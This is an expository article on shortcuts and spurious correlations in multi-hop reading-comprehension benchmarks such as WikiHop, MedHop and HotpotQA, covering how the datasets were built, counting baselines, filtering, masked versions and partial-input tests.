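# Shortcuts in Multi-Hop Reading-Comprehension Benchmarks: WikiHop and Its Successors

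## How WikiHop and HotpotQA pose multi-hop questions

Multi-hop reading comprehension is the task of answering a question by combining facts from two or more documents. Each step from one fact to the next is a hop. Researchers test whether models can do this with benchmarks, which are large collections of questions with known answers. The best-known benchmarks take their texts from Wikipedia. Soon after their release, researchers found that models could answer many of the questions without combining facts.

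*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) uses the WikiHop query (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?) as its opening example. A model receives the query, a list of candidates that includes Iran, India, Pakistan and Somalia, and a set of short texts from Wikipedia. It must pick the candidate that replaces the question mark. The text on the Hanging Gardens describes terraced gardens in Mumbai with sunset views over the Arabian Sea, but does not state the country. The text on Mumbai describes it as the most populous city in India. The model is meant to combine the two facts that the gardens are in Mumbai and that Mumbai is in India. The wrong candidates come from a third text, which lists the countries around the Arabian Sea.

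Even this example can be answered without multi-hop reasoning. The query includes the word "Mumbai", so anyone who knows where Mumbai is can answer without reading a document. In the excerpts that Welbl and colleagues print, India appears in two texts and each of the other three countries appears in one, so choosing the country mentioned in the most texts also gives India.

### The assembly of WikiHop

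A program generated WikiHop's questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India). Deleting the object turns a triple into a query whose correct answer is the deleted object. The relation, here "country", is the query type.

The triples came from WikiReading, an earlier dataset that pairs Wikidata facts with the Wikipedia article on their subject. In 54.4% of WikiReading's examples, the article does not state the answer explicitly. Welbl and colleagues noticed that the articles it links to often state the answer, along with other plausible answers. They therefore dropped every question whose answer appears in the subject's own article.

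For each remaining question, the program searched for the answer breadth-first, starting at the subject's article and visiting all articles one link away before any that were two links away. It built chains of at most three documents and used only the first paragraph of each article, because the relevant facts tend to be there. Formally, the search runs over a graph with documents on one side and entities (people, places, things) on the other. A document connects to every entity it mentions, and an entity connects only to the article about it, so moving through the graph is equivalent to following links between Wikipedia articles.

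For a "country" query, the walk could stop at anything that answers a "country" question in WikiReading's training data, such as France or Russia. The stopping places it reached became the candidates, and the paragraphs on the way to them became the support documents. If the walk never reached the right answer, the program discarded the question. If Wikidata listed a second true answer to the same query (a person has two parents, for instance), the program excluded that answer from the stopping places so that exactly one candidate would count as correct. Wikidata does not list every true fact, so this rule can miss other true answers.

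If the documents contained only one country, a model could answer a "country" query by looking for a country. The walk therefore also collects the paths that lead to false candidates, so the model needs another basis for choosing. The model receives the documents in random order, with no record of the links between them.

Welbl and colleagues then removed questions with more than 64 support documents or 100 candidates, about 1% of the total, and removed some of the rest to weaken some of the statistical cues to the answer. The finished dataset has 51,318 questions, with 43,738 for training, 5,129 for development and 2,451 for testing. Training questions have 2 to 79 candidates (19.8 on average) and 3 to 63 support documents (13.7 on average). The questions are spread very unevenly across 277 query types. The most common type, "instance of", accounts for 10.7% of the training questions, "occupation"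 for 7.3%, and "country", the type in the showcase example, for 1.7%. The 25 most common types cover nearly three quarters of the questions.

Models are scored by accuracy, the share of questions for which they give the right candidate. Questions have about 20 candidates on average, but many have far fewer, so random guessing gets 11.5% on the test set, more than the average would suggest.

WikiHop was assembled entirely automatically. People were involved only afterwards, when they judged samples of the data and picked out a validated part of the test set. Some later papers misdescribe this procedure. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, write that annotators followed the links between documents and had to use several of them to get the answer. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*,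 describe the graph walk correctly but add that people filtered the resulting chains and questions by hand.

The difference matters because an automatic walk guarantees only that a path of links runs from the subject to a paragraph containing the answer. It does not guarantee that the texts along the path imply the answer, or that a reader needs the path. Two of the chains that Welbl and colleagues print from the dataset show both problems. For the query (Raik Dittrich, sport, ?) the answer is biathlon, and the chain runs from Dittrich to his sports club, whose main sports include biathlon. But the club's other sports include bobsleigh and luge, so the second document does not establish which one is his, whereas the first document describes Dittrich as a retired "biathlete". For the genre of the film *The Big Broadcast of 1937*, the chain goes from the film to one of its actresses, Shirley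 Ross, and from her to *The Big Broadcast of 1938*, which is a musical film but not the one in the query. The opening paragraph on the 1937 film already contains the words "musical comedy".

The formal definition of the task has the same gap. Mavi and colleagues count *a* as the answer to a multi-hop question *q*, given a set of documents *C*, if *C* has a subset *P* with more than one member such that *P* ⊨ (*a* answers *q*), where ⊨ means "implies". They require more than one member to exclude questions that a single document can answer, but the condition is too weak to do so. If one document implies the answer, any larger set containing it does too, so a single-document question meets the definition whenever *C* contains a second document. The definition also needs the condition that no single document in *C* implies the answer, and neither the filter on the subject's article nor the graph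 walk checks for this.

### HotpotQA and MedHop

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, raise similar objections to datasets built from databases. The database's list of relations limits what one can ask, and because the database is incomplete, a single sentence may answer a question meant to need several. They instead showed crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, two Wikipedia paragraphs and had them write a question that required both. The resulting dataset has 112,779 questions in ordinary English.

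In pilot studies, giving workers arbitrary paragraphs did not work because most sets of paragraphs have no interesting connection. Yang and colleagues therefore chose the pairs in two ways. For bridge questions, the first paragraph links to the article that begins with the second. To answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", for example, the reader must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. Yorke, whom the question does not name, is the bridge entity that connects the two hops. For comparison questions, both paragraphs come from one of 42 lists of similar things, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?"

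Yang and colleagues were already trying to prevent shortcuts when they included some comparison questions with yes-or-no answers. They point out that "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" is a poor question because the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer it. Asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires the reader to look up both.

Except on yes/no questions, HotpotQA requires the model to mark a span of words in the text as its answer, with no list of candidates to choose from. The two scores are exact match, which requires the same string as the reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Workers also marked the sentences they had relied on, called supporting facts. Researchers can use these to check whether a model can identify the evidence as well as give the answer.

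In the most widely used version of the test, the model receives the two paragraphs the worker saw and eight distractors, all in random order. A search program chose the distractors for the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. (A harder version supplies the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.) These distractors are a looser safeguard than WikiHop's because they may contain no plausible rival answer, whereas WikiHop's walk always brings in at least one that has served as an answer to the same query type.

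Yang and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty. They set aside 18,089 questions for training because the workers who wrote them had mostly produced questions that one paragraph could answer. They then trained a model on the remaining questions, and it answered 60% of them correctly with high confidence. They added those to the training data and drew the development and test questions only from the rest. This selection kept test questions that a good 2018 model did not answer correctly with high confidence, but it does not guarantee that they need two documents.

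When Yang and colleagues classified 100 development and test questions by hand, 42 required the reader to find a bridge entity first and 27 were comparisons. Another 15 asked for something that satisfies two descriptions, such as "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" One paragraph lists Dave Parker among the team's former members. The other introduces David Gene Parker, "nicknamed 'The Cobra'", as a former baseball player, so a reader can answer correctly without checking who played for the Pirates.

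MedHop, which Welbl and colleagues released with WikiHop, applies the same method to medicine. Its 2,508 queries all have the form (Leuprolide, interacts_with, ?), the candidates are other drugs, and the support documents are research paper abstracts. The intended chain links the two drugs through the proteins they affect.

Both larger datasets are still in use. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses WikiHop and reprints the Hanging Gardens example, and *KGCaRe* (2026) tests its question-answering method on 500 questions from HotpotQA's development set.

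### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Going straight for "The Cobra" is a shortcut, meaning a way to reach the right answer that skips at least one of the intended steps. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between some feature of the input and the right answer that comes from how the dataset was made, not from the evidence for the answer. For example, if "politician" were the right answer to a third of WikiHop's occupation queries, a model could do well by picking "politician" whenever it was on the list, without reading about anybody. That shortcut would rely on a spurious correlation, whereas the Cobra shortcut relies on valid evidence but uses less of it than the question was meant to require.

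Papers define "shortcut" differently. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a correlation in the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines it as a model's reliance on such a correlation. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no agreed formal definition.

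It is hard to say which correlations are spurious because many useful ones are also true. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that hold in the world (waterbirds tend to be near water) from those that data collection introduces (a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures). Wikipedia benchmarks mix the two. A text about Mumbai goes with the answer India because Mumbai is in India, but how often it does so in WikiHop depends on the graph walk. The strictest definition, which *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) takes from Gardner and colleagues, calls a feature *X* spurious unless the probability of each answer *Y* given that feature alone, P(*Y* | *X*), is the same for every *Y*. By that standard, the word "Mumbai" is a spurious cue for India. This seems too strict for questions about real places, since no faithful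 collection of them could meet it.

Answer type is a similar case. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that have no bearing on the answer, such as punctuation in a film review, from features that a reader needs but that do not settle the answer alone, such as the word "not". Answer type is the second kind, since a reader needs to know that a "country" query calls for a country. It becomes a shortcut only when a single candidate has the right type, because type alone is then enough to identify the answer.

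In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the positions changed. Both the intended rule and a shortcut can pass a test drawn from the same source as the training data, so such a test cannot show which one a model has learned.

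Testing a model on a different dataset can miss a shortcut if both datasets contain it. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, found this problem among question-answering datasets that researchers use as outside tests for one another. Models trained on the different datasets relied on the same types of shortcut, and choosing the "most robust" model by its score on an outside dataset could mean choosing one with 23% more dependence on shortcuts. This is a good reason to define a shortcut by the step it skips rather than by its failure on another dataset. WikiHop and HotpotQA both consist largely of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, so a shortcut learned on one could easily work on the other.

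### Existing, usable and used shortcuts

People who argue about these benchmarks often confuse three claims that need different evidence: that a dataset contains a shortcut, that some model can use it, and that a given model does use it.

Simple counting can often show whether a shortcut exists, but it has to cover the whole dataset. Picking the most frequently mentioned candidate gives the right answer to the Hanging Gardens question, but Welbl and colleagues found that its accuracy on the full WikiHop test set is 10.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

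Whether a shortcut is usable also depends on the model. Recognising "Mumbai" in the query helps only a model that has learned some geography, from its training questions or elsewhere. The usual evidence that a shortcut is usable is that a model succeeds with part of the input missing. If a model answers most of the questions without seeing the documents, the shortcut is certainly usable. But this does not show whether another model, given the documents, reads them, uses the shortcut, or does some of each.

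A model may rely on a weak shortcut even when better evidence is available. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with artificial classification data. The experiments separately varied how well a feature predicts the right answer and how easily a model can extract it. One feature, the "core", gave the right class 90% of the time, while the other was less accurate but had a stronger signal, which made it easier to extract. Because some reliance on a correlated feature is sensible, the study compared each trained network's reliance on the easy feature with that of the best possible classifier. When the easy feature was 85% accurate and its signal was 64 times as strong as the core's, networks relied on it too much, at the expense of the core. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. These were toy problems, not reading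 tasks, so they do not measure how large the effect is on WikiHop.

Finding out whether a particular model uses a shortcut requires testing that model. Štefánik and colleagues split test questions into those that a known shortcut solves and those that it does not, then measure how far the model's accuracy drops from the first group to the second. They tested models trained on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs, for shortcuts such as picking an answer close to the question's words in the text. When they trained the same kind of model on two other datasets, TriviaQA and SearchQA, the drop was about five times as large. However, questions without the shortcut may also be harder for other reasons. Changing the documents while keeping the question avoids this problem. If someone rewrote the text on Mumbai to put the city in Pakistan and a model still answered India,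 the model would probably not be getting its answer from that text.

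## Answer frequencies and document-answer co-occurrence in WikiHop

Before releasing WikiHop, Welbl and colleagues looked for shortcuts in it, mostly by counting, and found two regularities. Some answers are correct far more often than others, so a model can guess well from the query type alone. Some documents also tend to appear with one answer whatever the question is, so a model can guess even better from the set of documents. Welbl and colleagues discarded more than nine tenths of the training questions to weaken these regularities, but simple rules that use them still do far better than chance on the finished dataset.

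### Frequent answers

The first regularity comes from WikiReading, which supplied WikiHop's queries. Hewlett, Lacoste and colleagues (2016), in *WikiReading*, report that the answer "human" alone accounts for almost 7% of the dataset, while 54.7% of the answers are unique. To compare query types, they calculated a scaled entropy for each type *p*:

Ĥ(*p*) = H(*A*ₚ) / log |*A*ₚ|

Here *A*ₚ is the distribution of answers to that type of query, |*A*ₚ| is the number of different answers, and H is entropy. A query type scores 1 if its answers are all equally common and 0 if it has only one answer. Date of birth scores 0.916 and place of birth 0.795, so guessing a common answer helps little for these types. Occupation scores 0.588, country 0.518, "instance of" 0.429, and sex or gender 0.186.

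Welbl and colleagues found that the United States was the right answer to most "country" questions. To test how well such imbalances alone could predict answers, they used a rule they call majority-candidate-per-query-type. For each question, it picks the listed candidate that was most often the right answer to training questions of the same type. The rule reads no documents and ignores the subject of the query, so it gives the same answer to all occupation questions with the same candidates. It was right 41.2% of the time on the data before filtering.

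### Documents that signal an answer

The link walk produces the second regularity, the co-occurrence of certain documents with certain answers. A paragraph becomes a support document only if it lies on a path from the subject to some candidate. The opening paragraph of the London article can enter a "country" question because it leads to the candidate United Kingdom. The walk is more likely to reach London from a British subject than from a Chinese one, because articles on British subjects link to London more often. A model can therefore treat the presence of the London article as evidence that the subject is British, without reading the article.

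Wikipedia's standard opening sentences probably strengthen this effect. An article on an Italian village typically calls the place a *comune* and links to the article on that word, which begins by explaining that the comune is an administrative division in Italy. Before filtering, the comune article accompanied 8,785 training questions whose answer was Italy. Similarly, the article on FIFA, the governing body of world football, tends to indicate the answer "association football".

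Some of these documents are part of the intended reasoning. The article on towns defines a town as a human settlement, and it appeared with the right answer "human settlement" 5,092 times. If the first text describes the subject as a town, the two texts together imply that answer. The shortcut is to choose "human settlement" because the article on towns is present, without checking that the subject is a town.

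Welbl and colleagues measure the regularity with a count. For a document *d* and a candidate *c*:

cooccurrence(*d*, *c*) = the number of training questions that have *d* among their support documents and *c* as their right answer

Their document-cue rule uses this count to choose among the candidates *C*_q of a question *q* with support documents *S*_q:

answer = argmax over *c* in *C*_q of [ max over *d* in *S*_q of cooccurrence(*d*, *c*) ]

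The rule looks up each candidate's co-occurrence count with every supplied document and picks the candidate with the highest single count. Because it takes a maximum and not a sum, one document can determine the answer even if all the others point to a different candidate.

The co-occurrence count is a raw total. It isn't adjusted for how often the document appears or how often the candidate is on the list, so it partly measures how common the answer is. For example, an article on a state in the western United States has a count of 18,215 with the answer United States of America. Some of that total must come from the United States being the answer to so many questions. The document-cue rule therefore exploits both answer frequency and document-answer co-occurrence.

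### A worked example

Two published counts illustrate how the rule works and how it fails. Among the 527,773 training questions before filtering, the article on London accompanied the correct answer United Kingdom 21,920 times (4.2% of all questions), and the article on Shanghai accompanied the correct answer People's Republic of China 3,628 times (0.7%).

A hypothetical question might ask which country a bridge in Shanghai is in, with these two countries as the candidates. If the documents include the Shanghai article but not the London one, and no other document has a larger count with either country, China scores 3,628 and wins. The rule gives the correct answer without establishing where the bridge is.

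If the article on the bridge also mentions an engineering firm in London, the walk collects the London article too. China still scores 3,628, but the United Kingdom scores 21,920, so the rule picks the United Kingdom. It does so even if the text says plainly that the bridge is in Shanghai, because that statement has no effect on the counts.

Such failures were too rare to matter much. The document-cue rule answered 74.6% of questions correctly before filtering, compared with 11.5% for random guessing on the finished test set.

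### The filters and what they left

Welbl and colleagues took three measures:

- They removed questions until no single answer accounted for more than 0.1% of the dataset.
- They left out articles about the United States.
- They discarded every question with at least one document-candidate pair whose cooccurrence(*d*, *c*) was above 20.

If the cap applies to the finished dataset of 51,318 questions, the same answer can be correct for at most about 51 of them. This severely limits query types with few possible answers. Sex or gender made up 7% of WikiReading's training questions but is not among WikiHop's 25 most common types, possibly because of the cap.

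The third measure, as they describe it, applies to any candidate on the list, so the filter removes questions that contain a strong cue whether or not the cue points to the right answer. It would therefore remove the Shanghai bridge question even in the version with the London article, where the document-cue rule fails.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document-cue | 74.6% | 36.7% |
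| Majority candidate per query type | 41.2% | 38.8% |
| TF-IDF | 43.8% | 25.6% |
| Training questions | 527,773 | 43,738 |

TF-IDF is a standard search-engine method for scoring how well a text matches a set of words, with more weight given to rare words. For each candidate, the baseline searches the support documents for the combined words of the query and the candidate, then picks the candidate with the best match in any single document. Unlike the other two rules, it uses the text, but it never combines documents. It scores 25.6%, more than twice the chance level, so word matching helps, though not very much.

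The filters weakened the document-cue rule, whose accuracy fell from 74.6% to 36.7%. It is unclear how much of this fall reflects a weaker association between documents and answers, because the rule also had only a twelfth as many training questions from which to count co-occurrences. With so few examples, it would have done somewhat worse even if London had appeared with the United Kingdom as reliably as before. Its accuracy after filtering was still more than three times the chance level.

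The majority rule lost only 2.4 points and became the strongest of the three, probably because a cap on the most common answers leaves large differences in frequency among the rest. Suppose that "journalist" was right for 40 occupation questions in training, and that the other candidates on some list were right once or never. The rule would pick "journalist", and a cap of about 50 would not prevent this. Flattening the overall distribution of answers would defeat the rule only if the candidates on each list were also about equally likely to be right.

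Both rules also work on the validated part of the test set, which contains questions for which most annotators judged that the answer follows from the texts and requires several of them. On these questions, the majority rule scores 44.2% and document-cue 41.7%, against 12.2% for random choice. Both scores are higher than on the full test set, so a question that requires several documents can still have an answer that is easy to guess.

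A fixed threshold of 20 also becomes a weaker filter as a dataset shrinks. The Shanghai pair accounted for 0.7% of the unfiltered training questions. At the same rate in a dataset with MedHop's 1,620 training questions, it would have a count of about 11 and pass the filter, although the document would be just as informative. Conversely, *Competency Problems* (2021) shows in a theoretical analysis that any amount of bias in data collection makes statistically significant correlations more likely as a dataset grows.

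*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) also argues that balancing too little is bound to leave spurious correlations, and that models able to exploit single words can also exploit some interactions between them. The same applies to documents, because the filter limits how often one document appears with one answer, but not how well two documents together, or a document and a query type together, predict that answer.

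These leftovers matter for judging the first neural models on WikiHop. Welbl and colleagues tested BiDAF, a 2016 reading model that matches question words with document words and marks an answer span, and FastQA, a simpler model of the same kind. BiDAF scored 42.9%, only 4.1 points more than the majority rule, and FastQA scored 25.7%, well below it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the neural models, though, because the counting rules choose from the list of candidates, whereas BiDAF and FastQA are not given the list and have to find the exact words of the answer in the documents.

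### Frequent drugs in MedHop

The problem is worse in MedHop. In the database behind MedHop, aspirin interacts with 743 other drugs, while isotretinoin interacts with only 34. Since MedHop has only one query type, the majority rule simply picks the listed drug that was right most often in training. This gets 58.4%, compared with 47.8% for BiDAF and 13.9% for random choice.

The way the program chooses wrong candidates probably adds to the effect. As in WikiHop, it never uses another true answer as a wrong candidate, so a drug with many known interactions can be a wrong candidate in fewer questions. Aspirin, for example, interacts with 743 drugs, and in questions about those drugs it can be on the list only as the right answer.

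MedHop was too small for filters as aggressive as WikiHop's. Welbl and colleagues needed another remedy, which they applied to both datasets.

### The masked version

In the masked version, one of 100 placeholders, chosen at random, replaces each candidate name in the candidate list and the documents. Welbl and colleagues give the example "Mumbai is the most populous city in MASK7." A candidate keeps the same placeholder throughout a question, so a model can still follow it from one document to another, but it generally has a different placeholder in the next question. India may be MASK7 in one question and MASK52 in another, so counting how often MASK7 was the correct answer in training doesn't show how often India was.

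With masking, neither the majority rule nor document-cue beats random choice on WikiHop, which scores 12.2% in the masked test. The majority rule's accuracy drops from 38.8% to 12.0%, and document-cue's from 36.7% to 7.4%. TF-IDF drops from 25.6% to 14.4%. On MedHop, the majority rule drops from 58.4% to 10.4%.

In *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2018) show how well a trained model can answer questions from names alone. Their model, Entity-GCN, builds a graph with a node for each mention of a candidate or of the query's subject. It links mentions that share a document or refer to the same thing, and passes information along the links. Each node normally also carries information about the surrounding sentence. In one experiment, they replaced this information with GloVe word vectors, which are the same in every context.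 The graph still showed that "Stockholm" and "Sweden" appear in the same document, but the model had no access to the words "is the capital of" between them.

This version still scored 59.2% on WikiHop's development set, more than Coref-GRU (56.0%), which did read the text. Without the links between mentions, it scored 51.2%. With the names masked, the two versions scored 11.1% and 11.6%, no better than guessing. The 51.2% result is close to a no-context baseline, a model that sees only the question and the candidates. Part of it may come from general knowledge, because GloVe learns its vectors from large amounts of text in which words like "Stockholm" and "Sweden" occur together. Either way, the names still held enough information after filtering to answer about half of the questions.

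Models that do read the text improve when placeholders replace the names. On the WikiHop test set, BiDAF rises from 42.9% to 54.5% and FastQA from 25.7% to 35.8%. Welbl and colleagues attribute this to the form of the answers. A model that marks a span must find both the start and the end of a multi-word name like "People's Republic of China", while a placeholder is a single word from a vocabulary of 100.

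De Cao and colleagues add two other reasons. The placeholders mark which parts of the text are possible answers, and they resolve differences in naming. Because Welbl and colleagues used Wikipedia's links to place the masks, "US" and "United States" can have the same placeholder, while in the unmasked version a model has to work out that both names refer to one country. Masking removes some cues and adds others, so a higher masked score does not show that a model reasons better when it cannot see the names.

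Later results fit this explanation. Cao, Fang and Tao (2019), in *BAG*, introduced another graph model and compared it with earlier ones on half of the development set:

| Model | Names visible | Names masked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastQA | 38.5% | 48.3% | 9.8 |
| BiDAF | 45.2% | 57.5% | 12.3 |
| Entity-GCN | 63.1% | 68.1% | 5.0 |
| BAG | 65.7% | 68.9% | 3.2 |

FastQA and BiDAF, which have to find possible answers for themselves, gain the most. The two graph models find the candidates' names in the text before they start, so the placeholders tell them less. Cao and colleagues suggest a different reason for BAG's small gain, namely that its matching of query and text gets less useful information from a placeholder than from a name. Both effects could be at work. (Their paper also lists FastQA and BiDAF results as development-set scores that are really the scores Welbl and colleagues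 report for the validated test questions.)

De Cao and colleagues also use the masked version to argue that WikiHop requires multi-hop inference. Without the graph component, which connects mentions to one another, their model scores 62.4% with names visible and 63.2% with names masked. They report that their best model beats these scores by 6.1 and 8.4 points, but it is an ensemble of five separately trained models and would be expected to do better for that reason alone. A single full model averages 65.1% and 70.4%, so the graph adds 2.7 points with names visible and 7.2 with names masked. Connecting the mentions helps more when the model cannot rely on the names. These smaller gains are weaker support for the claim about WikiHop as a whole, since the model without the graph already answers more than 60% of the questions correctly.

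On MedHop, masking has less benefit for BiDAF to offset the loss of the names, because the ordinary version already replaces each drug name with a single-word code. BiDAF's accuracy falls from 47.8% to 33.7%, as one would expect if it had learned which drugs are often right. However, FastQA rises from 23.1% to 31.3% on the same questions, so the single-word codes cannot be the whole explanation. Jiang, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Explore, Propose, and Assemble*, also regarded ordinary MedHop as biased towards the most frequent candidate, so they tested their model on the masked version as well. The model, which selects chains of documents, proposes an answer from each chain and then weighs the proposals, got 41.6%. This is clearly better than BiDAF but far below the 58.4% achieved by picking the most frequent drug when the names are visible.

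### Models given only the relevant documents

Masking introduces a cue of its own, which Welbl and colleagues ran into when they gave models only the documents on the path to the right answer. They wanted to know how well the models would do if they could pick out the relevant texts. The results on the full test sets were:

| Model and dataset | All documents | Relevant documents only |
|---|---|---|
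| BiDAF, WikiHop | 42.9% | 57.9% |
| BiDAF, masked WikiHop | 54.5% | 81.2% |
| FastQA, WikiHop | 25.7% | 44.5% |
| FastQA, masked WikiHop | 35.8% | 65.3% |
| BiDAF, MedHop | 47.8% | 86.4% |
| BiDAF, masked MedHop | 33.7% | 99.3% |
| FastQA, MedHop | 23.1% | 54.6% |
| FastQA, masked MedHop | 31.3% | 51.8% |

BiDAF could have scored 99.3% on masked MedHop without learning anything about how drugs interact. MedHop's documents tend to discuss only one candidate drug each, so once the documents about wrong candidates are removed, the right answer is often the only candidate left in the text. Masking then makes the answer easy to find. In the Hugging Face copy of the data, the drug in a masked query and the proteins keep their ordinary codes, such as DB00773 for a drug, and only the candidates have names like MASK51. A model can therefore succeed by looking for a word of that form. Welbl and colleagues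 recognise that models can learn what the placeholders look like. FastQA did not benefit from this, since it scored slightly lower with masks than without them.

The cue is much less useful when all the documents are present, because most MedHop questions then have nine placeholders to choose from. BiDAF's 33.7% in that condition is the better measure of its ability. But the experiment shows that hiding names removes only the shortcuts that depend on recognising a particular name.

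The WikiHop results have a similar weakness as evidence about reading. Welbl and colleagues conclude that learning to select relevant documents may be among the most promising directions for future models. But removing the irrelevant documents also removes many of the wrong answers. Picking out the path to the right answer requires knowing that answer, so a model that could do this unaided would already have mostly answered the question. The experiment does show that BiDAF performs much better when the texts mention few plausible wrong answers.

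### Limits of counting

A model that used these regularities could be at least as accurate as a simple rule based on them, but the rule's accuracy does not show that BiDAF or any other trained model uses them.

Experiments on other tasks show that models do not use every regularity available to them. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks trained on data with several predictive features often strengthened one and suppressed the others, sometimes even a feature that predicted the label perfectly. The favoured feature was usually the easiest to extract from the untrained network. A document-answer pair with a high count could therefore have little influence if another cue were easier for the model to extract.

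*Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) examines words that occur mostly with one label in sentence-pair datasets. On one dataset, three models predicted the associated label an average of 26% more often when they focused on such a word. On another, focusing on the word made almost no difference. The words in both datasets were selected for their correlation with a label, so this correlation was a poor predictor of the models' behaviour.

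Counting also cannot show which correlations are harmful; that requires knowledge of the subject. Using a toy model of language, *Informativeness and Invariance* shows that a feature can be correlated with a label even if changing the feature would not change the label. The London article in the bridge example is such a feature, since the bridge is in China whether or not the article is among the documents. A label can also depend on a feature without being correlated with it, so perfectly balanced counts would not prove that a document is irrelevant to the answer.

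BiDAF's overall score of 42.9% is close to the majority rule's 38.8%, but the two could be right on largely different questions, so the similar scores do not show whether BiDAF relies on that rule.

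## Models tested with part of the input withheld

A counting rule can exploit only the regularities that its designer thought of. Researchers can search more widely by training a model on part of the input and seeing how well it does. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe such a partial-input test in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
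2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

A model trained on full examples may fail on shortened ones just because they look unfamiliar, so researchers train a new model on the shortened examples. If the new model does much better than chance, the part it sees must contain information about the answer. If the task's designers intended the withheld part to be necessary, the dataset contains a usable shortcut.

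In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested models on five reading benchmarks with either the question or the passage withheld. Researchers had already run similar tests on questions about pictures and on pairs of sentences. For the passage-only models, Kaushik and Lipton gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only models, they replaced each passage with a random one or, where the answer had to come from the text, with gibberish that had the possible answers scattered through it.

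On some of the benchmarks, models given only the question scored about as well as models that also had the passage. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills a gap in the 21st. When the missing word was a verb, a question-only model got 55.7%, and the same model with the story got 52.5%. On one of the 20 artificial tasks in the bAbI collection, a question-only model got 91%, and the full model got 93%.

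Withholding input lowered scores much more on two benchmarks, CNN and SQuAD. On CNN, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6% without the passage and to 38.3% without the question. On SQuAD, F1 fell from 79.1% to 4.0% without the passage and to 14.8% without the question. CNN replaces the names in its news articles with placeholders, and SQuAD requires a span of text as the answer. Both features also matter for multi-hop benchmarks. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that every new reading dataset come with scores for models given only the question or only the passage.

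### The no-context baseline on WikiHop

Chen and Durrett built such a baseline for WikiHop. It works as follows:

1. A GRU, a type of network that reads text word by word, reads the query in both directions and turns it into a list of numbers, *h*_q.
2. A GRU does the same for the name of each candidate *c*ᵢ, giving *h*_cᵢ.
3. The model scores each candidate by score(*c*ᵢ) = *h*_cᵢᵀ *W* *h*_q, where *W* is a grid of weights learned from the training questions. These weights determine which features of a name go with which features of a query.
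4. The model picks the candidate with the highest score.

The model receives no documents at any step. It still answered 59.7% of WikiHop's development questions correctly, close to the scores of three published systems that use the documents. The best of these is Entity-GCN, a graph model by De Cao and colleagues.

| Model | Reads the documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coref-GRU | Yes | 56.0% |
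| No-context baseline | No | 59.7% |
| MHQA-GRN | Yes | 62.8% |
| Entity-GCN | Yes | 64.8% |

Chen and Durrett also note that the baseline beats BiDAF's 42.9%. This is a weaker point, since BiDAF doesn't receive the list of candidates.

They suggest that the baseline works partly by filtering candidates by type. In their example, the query asks for the employer of someone called Navarro, and the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only candidate that could be an employer. Names of the wrong type evidently still appear among WikiHop's candidates, even though its design should have prevented this by using only wrong candidates that had served as answers to the same query type in WikiReading.

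The baseline also does far better than the majority rule, which scores 38.8% on the test set, probably because the majority rule treats each name as a unit, while the network processes the words within it. The network can learn that names containing "university" are often employers, even if a particular university never appeared in training. WikiHop's filters limit how often a whole answer can be correct, but not how often a word can appear in correct answers. The network also receives the subject of the query, so a Spanish surname could make it more likely to choose a Mexican institution.

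### Finding the sentence that contains the answer

Another test by Chen and Durrett keeps all the text but prevents the model from using one sentence to interpret another. Their sentence-factored model compares the question with each sentence separately and gives the sentence a score. It converts the scores into probabilities *p*ᵢ that add up to 1, and training maximises

log Σ *p*ᵢ, summed over the sentences that contain the answer.

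At test time, the model picks the sentence with the highest score, and the choice counts as correct if that sentence contains the answer. A second version uses BiDAF's attention to match words in the question with words in the sentence.

| Method | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 6.5% | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| Simple version | 60.9% | 45.4% | 70.0% |
| BiDAF version | 66.1% | 57.2% | 88.0% |

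To answer one HotpotQA question, a model must name the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The model is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group and then find that its head office is in Delhi. But the sentence that mentions Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find the answer by matching those words to the question, without learning what the family owns.

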